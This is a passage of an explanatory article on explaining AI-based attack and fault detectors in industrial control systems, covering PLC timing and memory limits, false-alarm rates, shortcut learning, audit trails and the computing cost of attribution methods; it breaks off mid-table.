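# Explaining AI decisions in security-critical embedded and industrial control systems, and what explanation costs in efficiency

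## What is an industrial control system, and what does it mean to explain an AI decision in one?

An industrial control system is the equipment that runs a physical process such as water treatment, electricity distribution or car assembly. Sensors measure the process, controllers compute a response, actuators such as pumps and valves carry it out, and people supervise from operator screens. These systems are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. One use of machine learning in these systems is the detector, a model that raises an alarm when process values or network traffic look like an attack or a fault. Explaining an alarm means telling someone why the model raised it. The explanation takes extra computation, sometimes far more than the alarm did, and many of the devices involved are small and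 old and must meet strict timing requirements.

### A water tank and its levels

In a town's water system, a pump might fill a storage tank. A sensor measures the tank's level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and sets actuators, such as the pump, in a fixed, repeated cycle. The PLC compares the level with a set point, here 60% full, and turns the pump on or off. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The operator follows the level on a screen and can change the set point there. A database called a historian stores the plant's past sensor and actuator values. If the tank is far from the control room, a central server polls the PLC for data at intervals, for which NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples.

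Engineers usually sort this equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy published in 1992 by Theodore Williams's team at Purdue University. The International Society of Automation (ISA) acknowledges in *Building a Resilient World* that people have recently questioned whether the hierarchy still applies, but defends it as essential. It works well enough for showing where AI is used in a control system. The right-hand column below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

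| Purdue level | In the tank example | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump | Mostly none; the devices supply data for models elsewhere |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example for local anomaly detection |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screen | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
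| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems of the water company | Large language models and AI agents; threat detection across OT and IT data |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, describe a similar arrangement in which AI inspects products by camera, helps engineers write control programs and predicts when maintenance is needed, while the conventional controller remains central.

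### How much time there is

The tightest time limits are in the power grid. When a tree falls on a line, a protective relay detects the fault and opens a circuit breaker. The longer the line carries power, the more damage it does, including to substation equipment worth millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Latency Implications for Grid Communications* (2024). *Design and Validation Practices for Ethernet Networks* (Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues, 2014) reports that the communications standard IEC 61850-5 allows the fastest protection messages 3 milliseconds to arrive. For comparison, a relay with a physical output contact takes 3 to 10 milliseconds to operate, according to *GOOSE performance*, an engineering note on these messages.

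PLC cycles are slower and vary more. Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Processor Scan*, a short explainer for technicians, puts the typical cycle at 1 to 200 milliseconds. The right length depends on the process. In *ICSML*, Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos (2022) contrast manufacturing robots, which may have to respond within milliseconds when people are nearby, with petrochemical processes, which tolerate cycles of a second or more. The PLC has to finish all its computation within the cycle, and Doumanidis et al. warn that an overrun can be disastrous.

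There is no comparable number for operator alarms, since NIST leaves the acceptable delay to the individual installation. The polling intervals give a rough idea. If an operator's screen refreshes every 5 or 60 seconds, a few milliseconds make little difference, and the operator also needs time to read. So an explanation for the operator can probably take seconds, while one that the PLC computes within its own cycle must fit into the time left over by the control program.

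### How much computer there is

The devices differ even more than the deadlines do. Embedded devices, the least powerful, are computers built into equipment, usually around a microcontroller (a complete small computer on one chip). The edge gateway, the most powerful of a site's own hardware, collects data from the embedded devices and can run larger models. *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups* (Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues, 2026) cites a decision-tree method that runs on a chip with 2 kilobytes of working memory. Liu and colleagues ran their demonstration on a mini PC, a reasonable proxy for a gateway, with about four million times as much memory.

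| Device | Memory | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 2 KB working memory, 32 KB flash storage | No built-in decimal arithmetic | Zamora-Arranz and colleagues |
| Entry-level PLC (Allen Bradley Micro 810) | 2 KB | 2.5 microseconds per instruction | Doumanidis and colleagues |
| Mid-range PLC (Schneider Modicon M241) | 64 MB | 0.3 microseconds per instruction | Doumanidis and colleagues |
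| Siemens S7-1500 series PLC | 150 KB to 4 MB | 0.006 to 0.384 microseconds per instruction | Doumanidis and colleagues |
| Mini PC, gateway class | 8 GB | Intel i5 processor | Liu and colleagues |

PLC makers publish the time their processors take per instruction, which allows a rough estimate of how long a neural network would take to run. *All About PLCs*, an introduction for engineers, notes that no maker advertises its processors by gigahertz or gigabytes. One layer of a neural network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons needs about 10,000 multiplications and as many additions. On the mid-range PLC in the table, those 20,000 steps take about 6 milliseconds, more than half of a 10-millisecond cycle, not counting the time to fetch the numbers. On the entry-level PLC they take 50 milliseconds, and the 10,000 weights, at four bytes each, would need twenty times its memory. Makers average over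 different mixes of instructions, so these times are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. They are for a single forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output, and some explanation methods need a great many passes.

Detection can still run on the controller itself. Doumanidis and colleagues wrote a machine-learning framework in the standard PLC programming languages and used it to run an attack detector for a desalination plant inside the PLC. Zamora-Arranz and colleagues ran four algorithms, including a neural network, in acceptable time on a Siemens S7-1516. Mühlbauer reports in *Machine learning* that Siemens also sells an add-on module with a neural-network processor, and that the automation firm Beckhoff gives a response time under 100 microseconds for small neural networks on its controllers.

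Still, the software has to be rewritten for the device. Many PLCs cannot run general-purpose programs, and their languages forbid recursion and do not let a program request memory while it runs. An off-the-shelf explanation library written in Python cannot run on such a machine. These small machines will stay in use for years. NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, and Zamora-Arranz and colleagues note that many factories still run PLC models that are decades old.

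### Two kinds of detector

The first kind monitors the process. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes the common design. Engineers train a model on recordings of normal operation. At each moment, the model uses the last several readings from every sensor and actuator to predict the next ones, and the software compares the prediction with the actual readings. If the difference, called the reconstruction error, exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. A large part of the method's appeal is that training requires no examples of attacks, since attack data from real plants is scarce.

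Suppose the tank is 58% full and rising, and an attacker replaces the level reading with a false 50%. The PLC, whose set point is 60%, will keep the pump running until the tank overflows. With all values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the next comparison might look like this:

| Sensor | Predicted | Observed | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.0064 |
| Inflow | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
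| Outflow | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0004 |

One simple way to combine the gaps is to average their squares:

error = (0.0064 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) / 3 = 0.0023

If the engineers have set the threshold at 0.001, the alarm goes off. If the attacker had written 55% instead, the level's squared gap would have been 0.0009 and the average about 0.0005, so the alarm would not have gone off. A threshold of 0.0004 would catch that attack too, but ordinary noise would cause more false alarms.

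The error is a single number for the whole plant. Fung and colleagues observe that most proposed detectors report only whether the system is normal or anomalous, and leave the operator to find where the problem is. That is easy with three sensors, but with hundreds it is the main part of the job. The manipulated sensor does not always have the largest gap, because a false reading soon changes what the PLC and the pump do, which disturbs other values.

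The second kind of detector monitors the network, checking copies of the messages that pass between devices for signs of an attack. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026), a review from Riga Technical University, describes passive taps at the boundaries between Purdue levels and several ways to analyse the traffic. Signature-based systems compare messages with known malicious patterns; they give few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly-based systems learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Specification-based systems check traffic against rules that experts derive from the design of the process or protocol, and hybrids combine these methods. Some systems learn from labelled examples of attacks, which operators can rarely collect in a working plant. The review reports that detection reaches 99 to 100% for known attack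 patterns and falls to about 73% for new ones.

Each kind of detector can miss attacks that the other catches. An intruder who maps the control network doesn't change any tank level, so only the network detector can detect the intrusion. An attacker who has taken over the level sensor sends correctly formed messages from the correct address. The evidence is then physical, because the reported level does not rise even though water is flowing in faster than it flows out.

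They also differ in how easily a person can use an explanation. Each input to a process detector corresponds to a physical component, so, as Fung and colleagues point out, a list of the most suspicious inputs is also a list of places to inspect. Network detectors often work on derived quantities, such as the average interval between packets, and someone has to translate "packet interval, unusually short" into a statement about a pump. The review found few recent detectors that use the meaning of industrial messages, such as the code that shows whether a message in the common Modbus protocol reads or writes a value.

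### What the operator could get after the tank alarm

People use "explainable" to mean several different things, and a plant can have any one of them without the others. Suppose the tank alarm described above goes off at 03:12.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's output that a separate method computes afterwards. It is usually an attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in the output. The crudest kind divides up the error, here 93% to tank level, 6% to outflow and 1% to inflow. The operator then knows to check the level sensor first, but cannot tell from the scores whether the sensor is broken or under attack, or why the model predicted 58%.

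An interpretable model is one whose own structure people can read and check, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. For the tank, one rule might be to raise an alarm if inflow has exceeded outflow for 30 seconds and the level has not risen. An operator who sees that rule on the screen knows the actual reason for the alarm without needing a second method to explain it, and an engineer could have checked the rule months earlier. Someone had to know the process well enough to write the rule, or find an algorithm that could learn it from data.

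In CISA's guidance, transparency concerns how a system as a whole was developed and how it operates, while explainability concerns the reasoning behind an individual decision. Transparency is of little use to the operator at 03:12, but it may be very useful to the engineer the next morning. If the supplier's documents show that the training data came from before the plant replaced its pump, the engineer would have reason to doubt the predicted values.

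An audit trail is a stored record from which someone can reconstruct a decision. CISA's example logs timestamps, inputs and outputs. For the tank, the entry would hold the readings from the minutes before 03:12, the error of 0.0023, the threshold of 0.001, the model version and the time the operator acknowledged the alarm. It would not explain why the model produced that error, but an engineer could use the stored inputs and model version to compute an attribution the next day on an office computer, without adding load to the PLC. The historian alone is not enough for this, because it stores the sensor readings but not necessarily the detector's output.

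### Security, safety, and who acts

The tank alarm is part of security, which protects information and systems against tampering, disclosure and disruption. Preventing an overflow is a matter of functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Plants usually use separate equipment for functional safety. For example, a float switch near the rim of the tank might have its own controller, which cuts power to the pump when the level reaches 90%, regardless of the PLC's reading. In the attack above, this switch would prevent an overflow even if the detector missed the attack entirely. According to NIST, such safety systems are often independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure of one does not disable the other, though some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device.

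Safety and security conflict when a security measure interferes with the equipment it protects. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." An explanation routine that made a PLC overrun its cycle could well be unacceptable under this rule.

The use of an explanation also depends on what the detector does after raising an alarm. If it only notifies the operator, the explanation arrives before the decision and can improve it. If it shuts the inlet valve itself, an explanation can inform that decision only if the software computes it before the valve moves. Otherwise the explanation can only help people investigate afterwards, when a false alarm would already have interrupted the town's water. CISA makes a similar distinction between passive systems, whose recommendations people can review, and active ones, which influence control directly and can let trouble escalate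 before operators notice it. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because of delay. Even Liu and colleagues, who want AI at the core of industrial control, do not have it operate the actuator directly. In their demonstration, an AI agent wrote and installed the control program for a mock sorting line, with coloured lights in place of the motor, the sensor and the robot arm. The program that then ran was ordinary deterministic logic.

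## Why is explanation said to be necessary in critical infrastructure?

There are five main arguments for making AI decisions in critical infrastructure explainable. Operators have to find the component an attacker has manipulated, and they have to tell false alarms from real ones. Engineers have to check that a detector gets its good results for sound reasons. Investigators have to reconstruct decisions afterwards, and safety engineers have to know how a system can fail. Only the first of these needs clearly calls for an explanation of a single alarm while the plant is running. For the others, testing, record-keeping or a readable model helps more than such an explanation.

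### How far AI has spread in OT security

Surveys suggest that AI was still uncommon in OT security in 2026. The most direct figure, in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), comes from the analyst firm Takepoint. Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) describes the firm as independent and adoption as uneven, but two security vendors sponsored the research, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as robust.

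The nearest figure that doesn't come from a vendor is from a survey of 696 practitioners by SANS, a security training institute, reported by Zorz (2026) in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of the past year's incidents, more than any other method. Not all such platforms use machine learning, so the figure reflects how much plants depend on automated detection rather than on AI. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that industrial companies are adopting AI of all kinds faster than they are adding security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security.

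Researchers often blame the low uptake of AI detectors on a lack of explanations. In *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* (Communications of the ACM), Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick calls this lack a major barrier to using the detectors in real systems. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, suspect that plants deploy so few partly because training data is hard to get and the detectors are hard to tune. In the SANS survey, 43% named budget as the main obstacle to expanding their detection platforms. Explanations may well help adoption, but nobody seems to have shown that their absence is the main reason uptake is low.

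### Finding the manipulated component

To recover from an attack, operators have to know which component to repair, replace or stop trusting, and most detectors do not identify it. Daisuke Mashima of the Singapore University of Technology and Design therefore argues in Communications of the ACM that alarms have to come with an explanation, and that helping operators find the cause is as important as detecting the attack.

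Research on control rooms supports both premises. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how operators respond to alarms, reports that plants typically do not automate recovery from safety-related alarms because the possible causes vary too widely. An operator therefore has to diagnose the problem. A single fault may set off several alarms at once, as *OperAItor* (2026) notes of a benchmark chemical process with 22 alarms. By then, the plant's controllers may already have reached their limits in compensating for the fault.

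One objection is that an explanation may come too late to help. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, generated attacks designed to put a plant past recovery before any alarm goes off, and tested them against two detectors. The plant was already past recovery in 72% of the attacks that one detector caught and 80% of those that the other caught. In one case the operator immediately took the correct step, but the tank overflowed because the inlet valve took about three seconds to close. An explanation would not have helped, since the operator already knew what to do.

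Those percentages are for attacks designed to produce this outcome, so they don't measure how common it is. Many real incidents are much slower. Zorz reports that defenders in the SANS survey caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, so most took longer to detect. When an intrusion has gone undetected for a day, a minute spent computing an explanation adds little delay.

This argument requires each alarm to be explained, but not necessarily by a separate method. Wolsing and colleagues describe a simple detector called MinMax, which learns the highest and lowest value of each measurement in normal operation and widens these limits by an adjustable margin. It raises an alarm when a measurement leaves the limits, so the alarm itself identifies the sensor. However, MinMax would miss the attack on the water tank, because a false reading of 50% is well within the tank's usual range.

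### Telling false alarms from real ones

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the rarity of attacks is still a main cause of alert fatigue, two decades after Axelsson analysed the problem for intrusion detection.

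Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, gives a useful conversion. A detector that decides once every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal moments, the control room gets about three false alarms a day, and at 1% it gets about 29. Now suppose that the plant suffers one attack a year, which lasts an hour, and that the detector flags every moment of it:

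true alarms in a year = 120

false alarms in a year = 0.001 × 2,880 × 365 ≈ 1,051

share of alarms that are true = 120 / (120 + 1,051) ≈ 10%

So nine in ten alarms are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of normal moments. Published detectors often do worse. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* gives false-positive rates of 0.8 to 2.1% for hybrid detectors in controlled tests. At one decision every 30 seconds, those rates would produce 23 to 60 false alarms a day.

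Explanation is said to be necessary because operators have to check each of these alarms, which takes longer when they do not know what triggered it, and a cautious operator may stop the process to be safe. On this argument, an explanation would save time and prevent needless shutdowns. The same review argues that ambiguous alerts burden operators and erode their trust. The evidence for the burden comes mostly from office IT. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), for example, cites a figure of 64% of security teams feeling overwhelmed by false positives. There appears to be no public count of plants that shut down because of a false alarm from an AI detector.

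An explanation doesn't remove false alarms, while a higher threshold or a different model can. An engineer might therefore prefer a better detector to an explanation, and Blakely's results give that view some support. Blakely simulated nine kinds of attack on data from a real test facility, a loop of hot liquid sodium, and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For seven of the nine, the best of the classical statistical methods caught essentially every disturbed moment. The neural networks never caught more than 12%. A plant with a poor neural detector would gain more by replacing it than by explaining it. However, the classical methods caught only 6% of an attack that made flows oscillate and none of one that replayed old readings, so some operators will want additional detectors, and somebody will have to check the extra alarms.

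It is unclear how much an explanation helps an operator respond to an alarm. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) judges alarms from water-treatment data by their timing and the components they name. One alarm came 18 minutes after an attack on a level sensor had ended and did not name that sensor, so the researchers counted it as false. Another came during an attack and named the valve under attack, so they counted it as real. The researchers could make these judgments because they had a timetable of the attacks. An operator would have had only the list of components and might reasonably have inspected the wrong valve.

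By this argument, testing is needed first, to establish the false-alarm rate at the plant itself, and then an explanation of the alarms that remain. Only experiments with operators can show whether such explanations lead them to the right cause.

### Good scores for bad reasons

A model can base its decisions on patterns that have nothing to do with attacks and still score well if the test data contain the same patterns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcuts" for such decision rules, which work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. So someone has to look at how the model decides before a plant relies on it.

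The main evidence in network security comes from *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined published models whose code and data were public. Its tool, Trustee, trains a decision tree to imitate an opaque model and then prunes the tree until an expert can read it.

One of the models was a neural network that separates VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its published precision and recall were 99.9% or higher. A decision tree with three decision points reproduced all its decisions on the test cases. The tree's first decision depended on byte 49 of the input. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, which shifted the later bytes. As a result, byte 49 held a protocol number in one group and part of a network card's address in the other. The network had learned a difference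 in recording format that is unrelated to VPNs.

A second model recognised 13 kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, which makes a server leak the contents of its memory. In the training data, the attacker never closed the connection between messages. When Jacobs and colleagues used the same tool to generate 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close the connection each time, the model detected none of them.

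The third was an intrusion detector with an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so a counter that each router reduces as it forwards a packet was enough to tell them apart. On traffic from a university campus, the average F1 fell to 0.28, and the detector recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

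None of these three cases came from an industrial plant, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that a handful of reproducible models does not represent the whole field. The trees were also incomplete. Altering the three bytes in the VPN tree did not change the neural network's accuracy, because the network had other shortcuts available. Its F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 only after the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. The tree helped them find the problem, but they needed tests on altered data to learn its extent.

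Members of the same group later built explanation into the training process. In *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), they extracted a tree, found the shortcut, collected new data without it and retrained, repeating this until no obvious shortcut remained. Results from LIME and SHAP, two common attribution methods, were consistent with the trees but were not enough to determine whether a model had learned a shortcut. *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (2025), by Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, reported that none of nine reproducible models was credible and traced the problem in every case to the training data. Seven of the nine were already in the 2022 study, so this extends the earlier result more than it confirms it.

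Other groups have found shortcuts without explaining any model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched 19 public datasets for fields that correlate suspiciously well with the labels. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, split the data so that no computer that opened a connection in the training data also opened one in the test data. One leading model's F1 on VPN traffic then fell from 78.3% to 23.2%. They also found that importance scores can be misleading. On one dataset, the destination address ranked among the five most important fields in two thirds of the runs, yet a model retrained without it did just as well.

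Wolsing and colleagues also used testing to find a similar problem with industrial data. They trained a standard classifier on traffic from a miniature gas pipeline. Its detection rate fell steadily from 98.7% with about 48,000 attack examples to about 44% with 5,000, which suggests that it had largely memorised particular attacks.

Some philosophers doubt that engineers need explanations here. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and argues that well-tested accuracy matters more than an explanation. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often reach without it. On this view, a detector whose measured performance is good enough needs no further justification.

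The best reply is that tests cannot cover future attacks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found that good test results do not guarantee good results in a new setting, and some of their examples are medical. A drug trial can at least recruit patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug, but nobody can test a detector on future attackers, and few plants have any attack data of their own. Blakely's neural detectors caught 89% or more of the disturbed moments for two of seven attacks on a simulated chemical plant, and did far worse on the sodium loop. The two processes differ in many ways, so simulation may not be the only cause of the gap, but the simulator results alone would have badly misled a buyer.

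London's position still holds if the tests are demanding enough, with data from other sites, new attack variants and no overlap between training and test data. An explanation of the whole model then helps engineers decide which tests to run. Explanations of single alarms are poorly suited to this, and Jacobs and colleagues reject using them for it. They also consider inherently readable models impractical for much network data, whereas the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would use such models instead of explaining opaque ones.

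### Reconstructing a decision afterwards

After an incident, investigators have to establish what the detector did, what data it had and whether people responded reasonably. They can't do this if the supplier has since updated the model or the readings are gone. So a plant has to be able to account for past decisions, and some laws require it to keep records for this purpose.

An audit trail is enough to satisfy this argument. A thorough one might follow the example of Blakely, who recorded the exact software version and a fingerprint of the input data for each experimental result, and fixed the random numbers in advance. A plant that kept the same information, along with the inputs themselves, could rerun a disputed decision months later.

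Storing explanations in place of inputs would be a mistake. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed model with identical settings. Most of the resulting trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time, and the researchers added a step that picks the most consistent tree. An investigator who has only the original explanation can't tell whether it was one of the less consistent trees, but one who has the inputs and the model can repeat the analysis or try another method. Krishnan seems right here that the goal is accountability and that a good record achieves most of it.

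### Knowing how a system can fail

Safety engineers have to argue that when equipment fails, it will fail in ways they have foreseen and prepared for. If nobody can foresee how an opaque model will fail, they cannot make that argument, and the model should not be used in a safety-related role. Willinger and colleagues apply a similar standard to networks. They say people should be able to predict when a model is likely to fail, above all if it makes high-stakes decisions, and they give nuclear reactors as an example.

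This is the best of the five arguments for interpretable models, and Blakely illustrates it well. One detector in the study scores how quickly readings change. An engineer who knows that rule can work out, without testing, that it will miss a sensor whose readings are all wrong by the same amount, because the differences between consecutive readings stay the same. On the sodium loop, the detector did no better than chance against such an attack, however large the error. A sensor frozen at one value is even harder for it to catch, because the readings change less than those of a healthy sensor, which always contain some noise. A second detector that compares levels caught the frozen sensors perfectly, so an engineer who understands both rules can combine them. The rule did not predict every result, however. In one simulator test the first detector did worse than chance, and Blakely could not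 explain why.

Many engineers would say that independent protection, such as the water tank's float switch, makes explanation unnecessary, because they can base their safety argument on the switch, which they understand, and treat the detector as an extra. This argument is convincing for an overflow.

The case for relying on independent protection is less convincing where stopping is dangerous. In a model factory, Abbas and colleagues describe a robot that is about to collide with another but cannot safely make an emergency stop, because it might drop the part it is carrying. In their chemical plant example, the prescribed recovery steps could overload the equipment that neutralises toxic gas. Independent protection also covers only the hazards it was designed for, and it does nothing about the cost of needless interruptions. Engineers who rely on it still have to show that it covers every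 serious harm the model could cause, and if they can't, they need a model whose failures they can predict.

### Detectors that advise and detectors that act

The balance between these arguments depends on what the detector is allowed to do without a person's approval. It may be allowed only to advise the operator, to isolate equipment (such as by cutting a controller off from the network), or to intervene in the process itself (such as by closing a valve).

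| | Advises | Isolates equipment | Changes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | Time spent checking | Loss of a device or connection | Disturbed or interrupted process |
| Decision left to the operator | How to respond | Whether to reconnect | Whether to take over |
| What the plant needs most beforehand | A tolerable false-alarm rate | Tests on the plant's own data, and a way to run without the device | Predictable failures and independent protection |

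The arguments about locating components and sorting alarms apply fully only to an advisory detector, because an automatic one acts before anyone has read its explanation. This is a serious problem for people who want both automation and explanations, since automation is most attractive when time is shortest. If an attack leaves only seconds for recovery, as in the cases of Abbas and colleagues, the plant has a good reason to let software act, but nobody has time to review an explanation first.

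The explanation can still help someone decide whether to undo the action, and that decision may be urgent. In the SANS survey, only 15% of practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours, and Zorz reports that 40% did not know. A false alarm that cuts a plant off from its control room could therefore do damage within days. *Managing the unexpected* adds that operators of highly automated plants may have to step in suddenly after long periods with little to do. They would need to know quickly what the software did and which readings prompted it.

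However, most of the justification for an automatic detector has to come before it is given control. Jacobs and colleagues define trust in a model as being comfortable with handing control to it, and they designed Trustee for examining a model before that point. For the water tank, engineers might reasonably let a detector close the inlet valve by itself once they had tested it on the town's own data, because a tank that is 58% full can supply the town for a while without inflow. Letting it change the set point would be harder to justify, since a wrong value could go unnoticed until the tank had run low.

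## How do explanation methods work, and how does their computing cost grow?

An operator looking for a manipulated component needs a score for each sensor and actuator, and the methods that compute these scores differ in how much computation they need. For a detector with 51 inputs, ranking the sensors by reconstruction error takes no extra forward passes, while SHAP can take 215,000. Most of the difference comes from how each method determines what the model would have done with other inputs.

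Some explanation methods use the model's internal calculations, while others only feed it altered inputs and compare the outputs. Fung and colleagues, who adapted eight methods to plant detectors, assumed that the operator can see everything inside the model. An operator that bought its detector as a sealed product can use only the second kind of method, and only if the supplier allows altered inputs.

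### Ranking by reconstruction error

By the time an alarm goes off, the detector has already computed a prediction for every sensor. The cheapest explanation sorts the sensors by their squared gaps:

score of sensor j = (observed value − predicted value)²

For the tank alarm, this ranks the level first, well ahead of outflow and inflow. Computing the scores for 51 sensors takes about 100 arithmetic steps, which even the entry-level PLC could do in about a quarter of a millisecond, plus some time for sorting.

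The ranking doesn't show which earlier readings led the model to predict 58%. An attacker who falsifies the inflow reading can make the model predict the wrong level, and the largest gap may then appear at the level sensor, which is working correctly. The other methods try to trace the error back to the model's inputs.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map uses gradients. The gradient for an input measures how much the output changes per small change in that input. In the version that Fung and colleagues adapted to plant detectors, the output is the reconstruction error, and the software multiplies each gradient by the reading itself:

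score of input i = reading i × gradient of the error for reading i

Suppose raising one past inflow reading from 0.40 to 0.41 would raise the error from 0.0023 to 0.0025. The gradient is then 0.0002 / 0.01 = 0.02, and the score is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008.

The software doesn't have to try out each change, because a backward pass computes the gradients for all inputs at once. The pass starts at the error and works back through the network layer by layer. In the layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons from the earlier PLC estimate, passing the gradient back to the inputs uses the same weights as the forward pass and takes as many multiplications. A saliency map therefore takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, however many inputs there are.

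Multiplying by the reading means that a closed valve recorded as 0 always gets a score of 0, even if the attacker closed it.

Gradients can also be misleadingly small. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model with a single input x and the output 1 − e^(−5x). The output is 0 at x = 0 and 0.993 at x = 1, so the input is responsible for the whole rise. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. A detector that outputs a probability of attack could behave the same way, and its gradients would then be smallest when its predictions are most certain.

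A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added, because plain saliency maps can change a lot when the input changes slightly. Fung and colleagues used 50 copies, which takes about as much computation as 100 forward passes.

### Why gradients take extra memory

When a network only predicts, the software can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of those values again, because the gradient through a neuron depends on how steeply the neuron was responding, which depends on its value during the forward pass. The software therefore has to store these values or spend time recomputing them.

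Some of Fung and colleagues' detectors were recurrent networks, which read the time steps one after another, with two layers of 64 units and a window of 50 time steps. To predict, such a network needs memory for about 128 unit outputs at a time, or 512 bytes at four bytes each. A backward pass needs the outputs from all 50 steps, which is 6,400 values or about 26 kilobytes, and the networks' internal gates add more. That would fit on a Siemens S7-1500 but not on the entry-level PLC or the microcontroller with 2 kilobytes of working memory. These intermediate values have to be in working memory. The network's weights take up more space, but they don't change, so a microcontroller can keep them in flash storage.

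Deployment software can also prevent some explanation methods from working. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *ONNXExplainer*, point out that the usual frameworks freeze a trained network for deployment and keep only the forward calculation. The SHAP library's gradient-based explainers then don't work, because they rely on the training framework to compute gradients. Zhao and colleagues had to write gradient rules for more than 25 operations so that a network in the widely used ONNX format could include its own explanation routine.

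### Changing one input at a time

A counterfactual attribution measures how the score changes when one input is replaced with a baseline value that represents normal operation, and it needs no gradients. Fung and colleagues used each sensor's average during normal operation as the baseline.

Suppose a detector computes an alarm score from a level sensor L, a pump P and a valve V. An input is "present" if the detector gets its actual value and "absent" if it gets the baseline value instead. The valve never changes the score, so there are four different cases:

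| Inputs present (with or without V) | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| L | 0.50 |
| P | 0.20 |
| L and P | 0.90 |

Fung and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The subtractive version removes one input from the actual readings, so L scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and P scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The additive version starts from the baseline and adds one input, so L scores 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 and P scores 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10.

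Neither version's scores add up to the actual rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. The subtractive scores sum to 1.10 and the additive ones to 0.50. L and P together raise the detector's score by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because the detector treats a low level as suspicious mainly when the pump is running. The additive version misses this joint effect, and the subtractive version counts it twice.

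Either version needs one forward pass per input, so a system with 51 sensors and actuators needs 51 passes. The detector has already computed the score for the actual readings, and the software can store the baseline score in advance.

In other work, a counterfactual explanation often means the smallest change that would have prevented the alarm. For the tank, the explanation might be that a reported level of 55% would not have set off the alarm. The software has to search for such a change, and the amount of computation depends on how many candidates it has to try.

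### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with the levelled-off curve by computing gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the actual input. The software moves all inputs from baseline to actual value in small equal steps, computes the gradients at each step, and averages them:

share of input i = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient for input i along the way

With infinitely many steps, the shares sum exactly to the difference between the actual input's score and the baseline's score. Sarpong and Commey describe 20 to 300 steps as typical, and Fung and colleagues used 200. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so 200 steps take about as much computation as 400 forward passes.

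The levelled-off curve 1 − e^(−5x) shows what the steps buy. The correct share is 0.993. Taking the gradient at the end of each step, as in the formula of Fung and colleagues, gives:

| Steps | Cost in forward passes | Estimated share |
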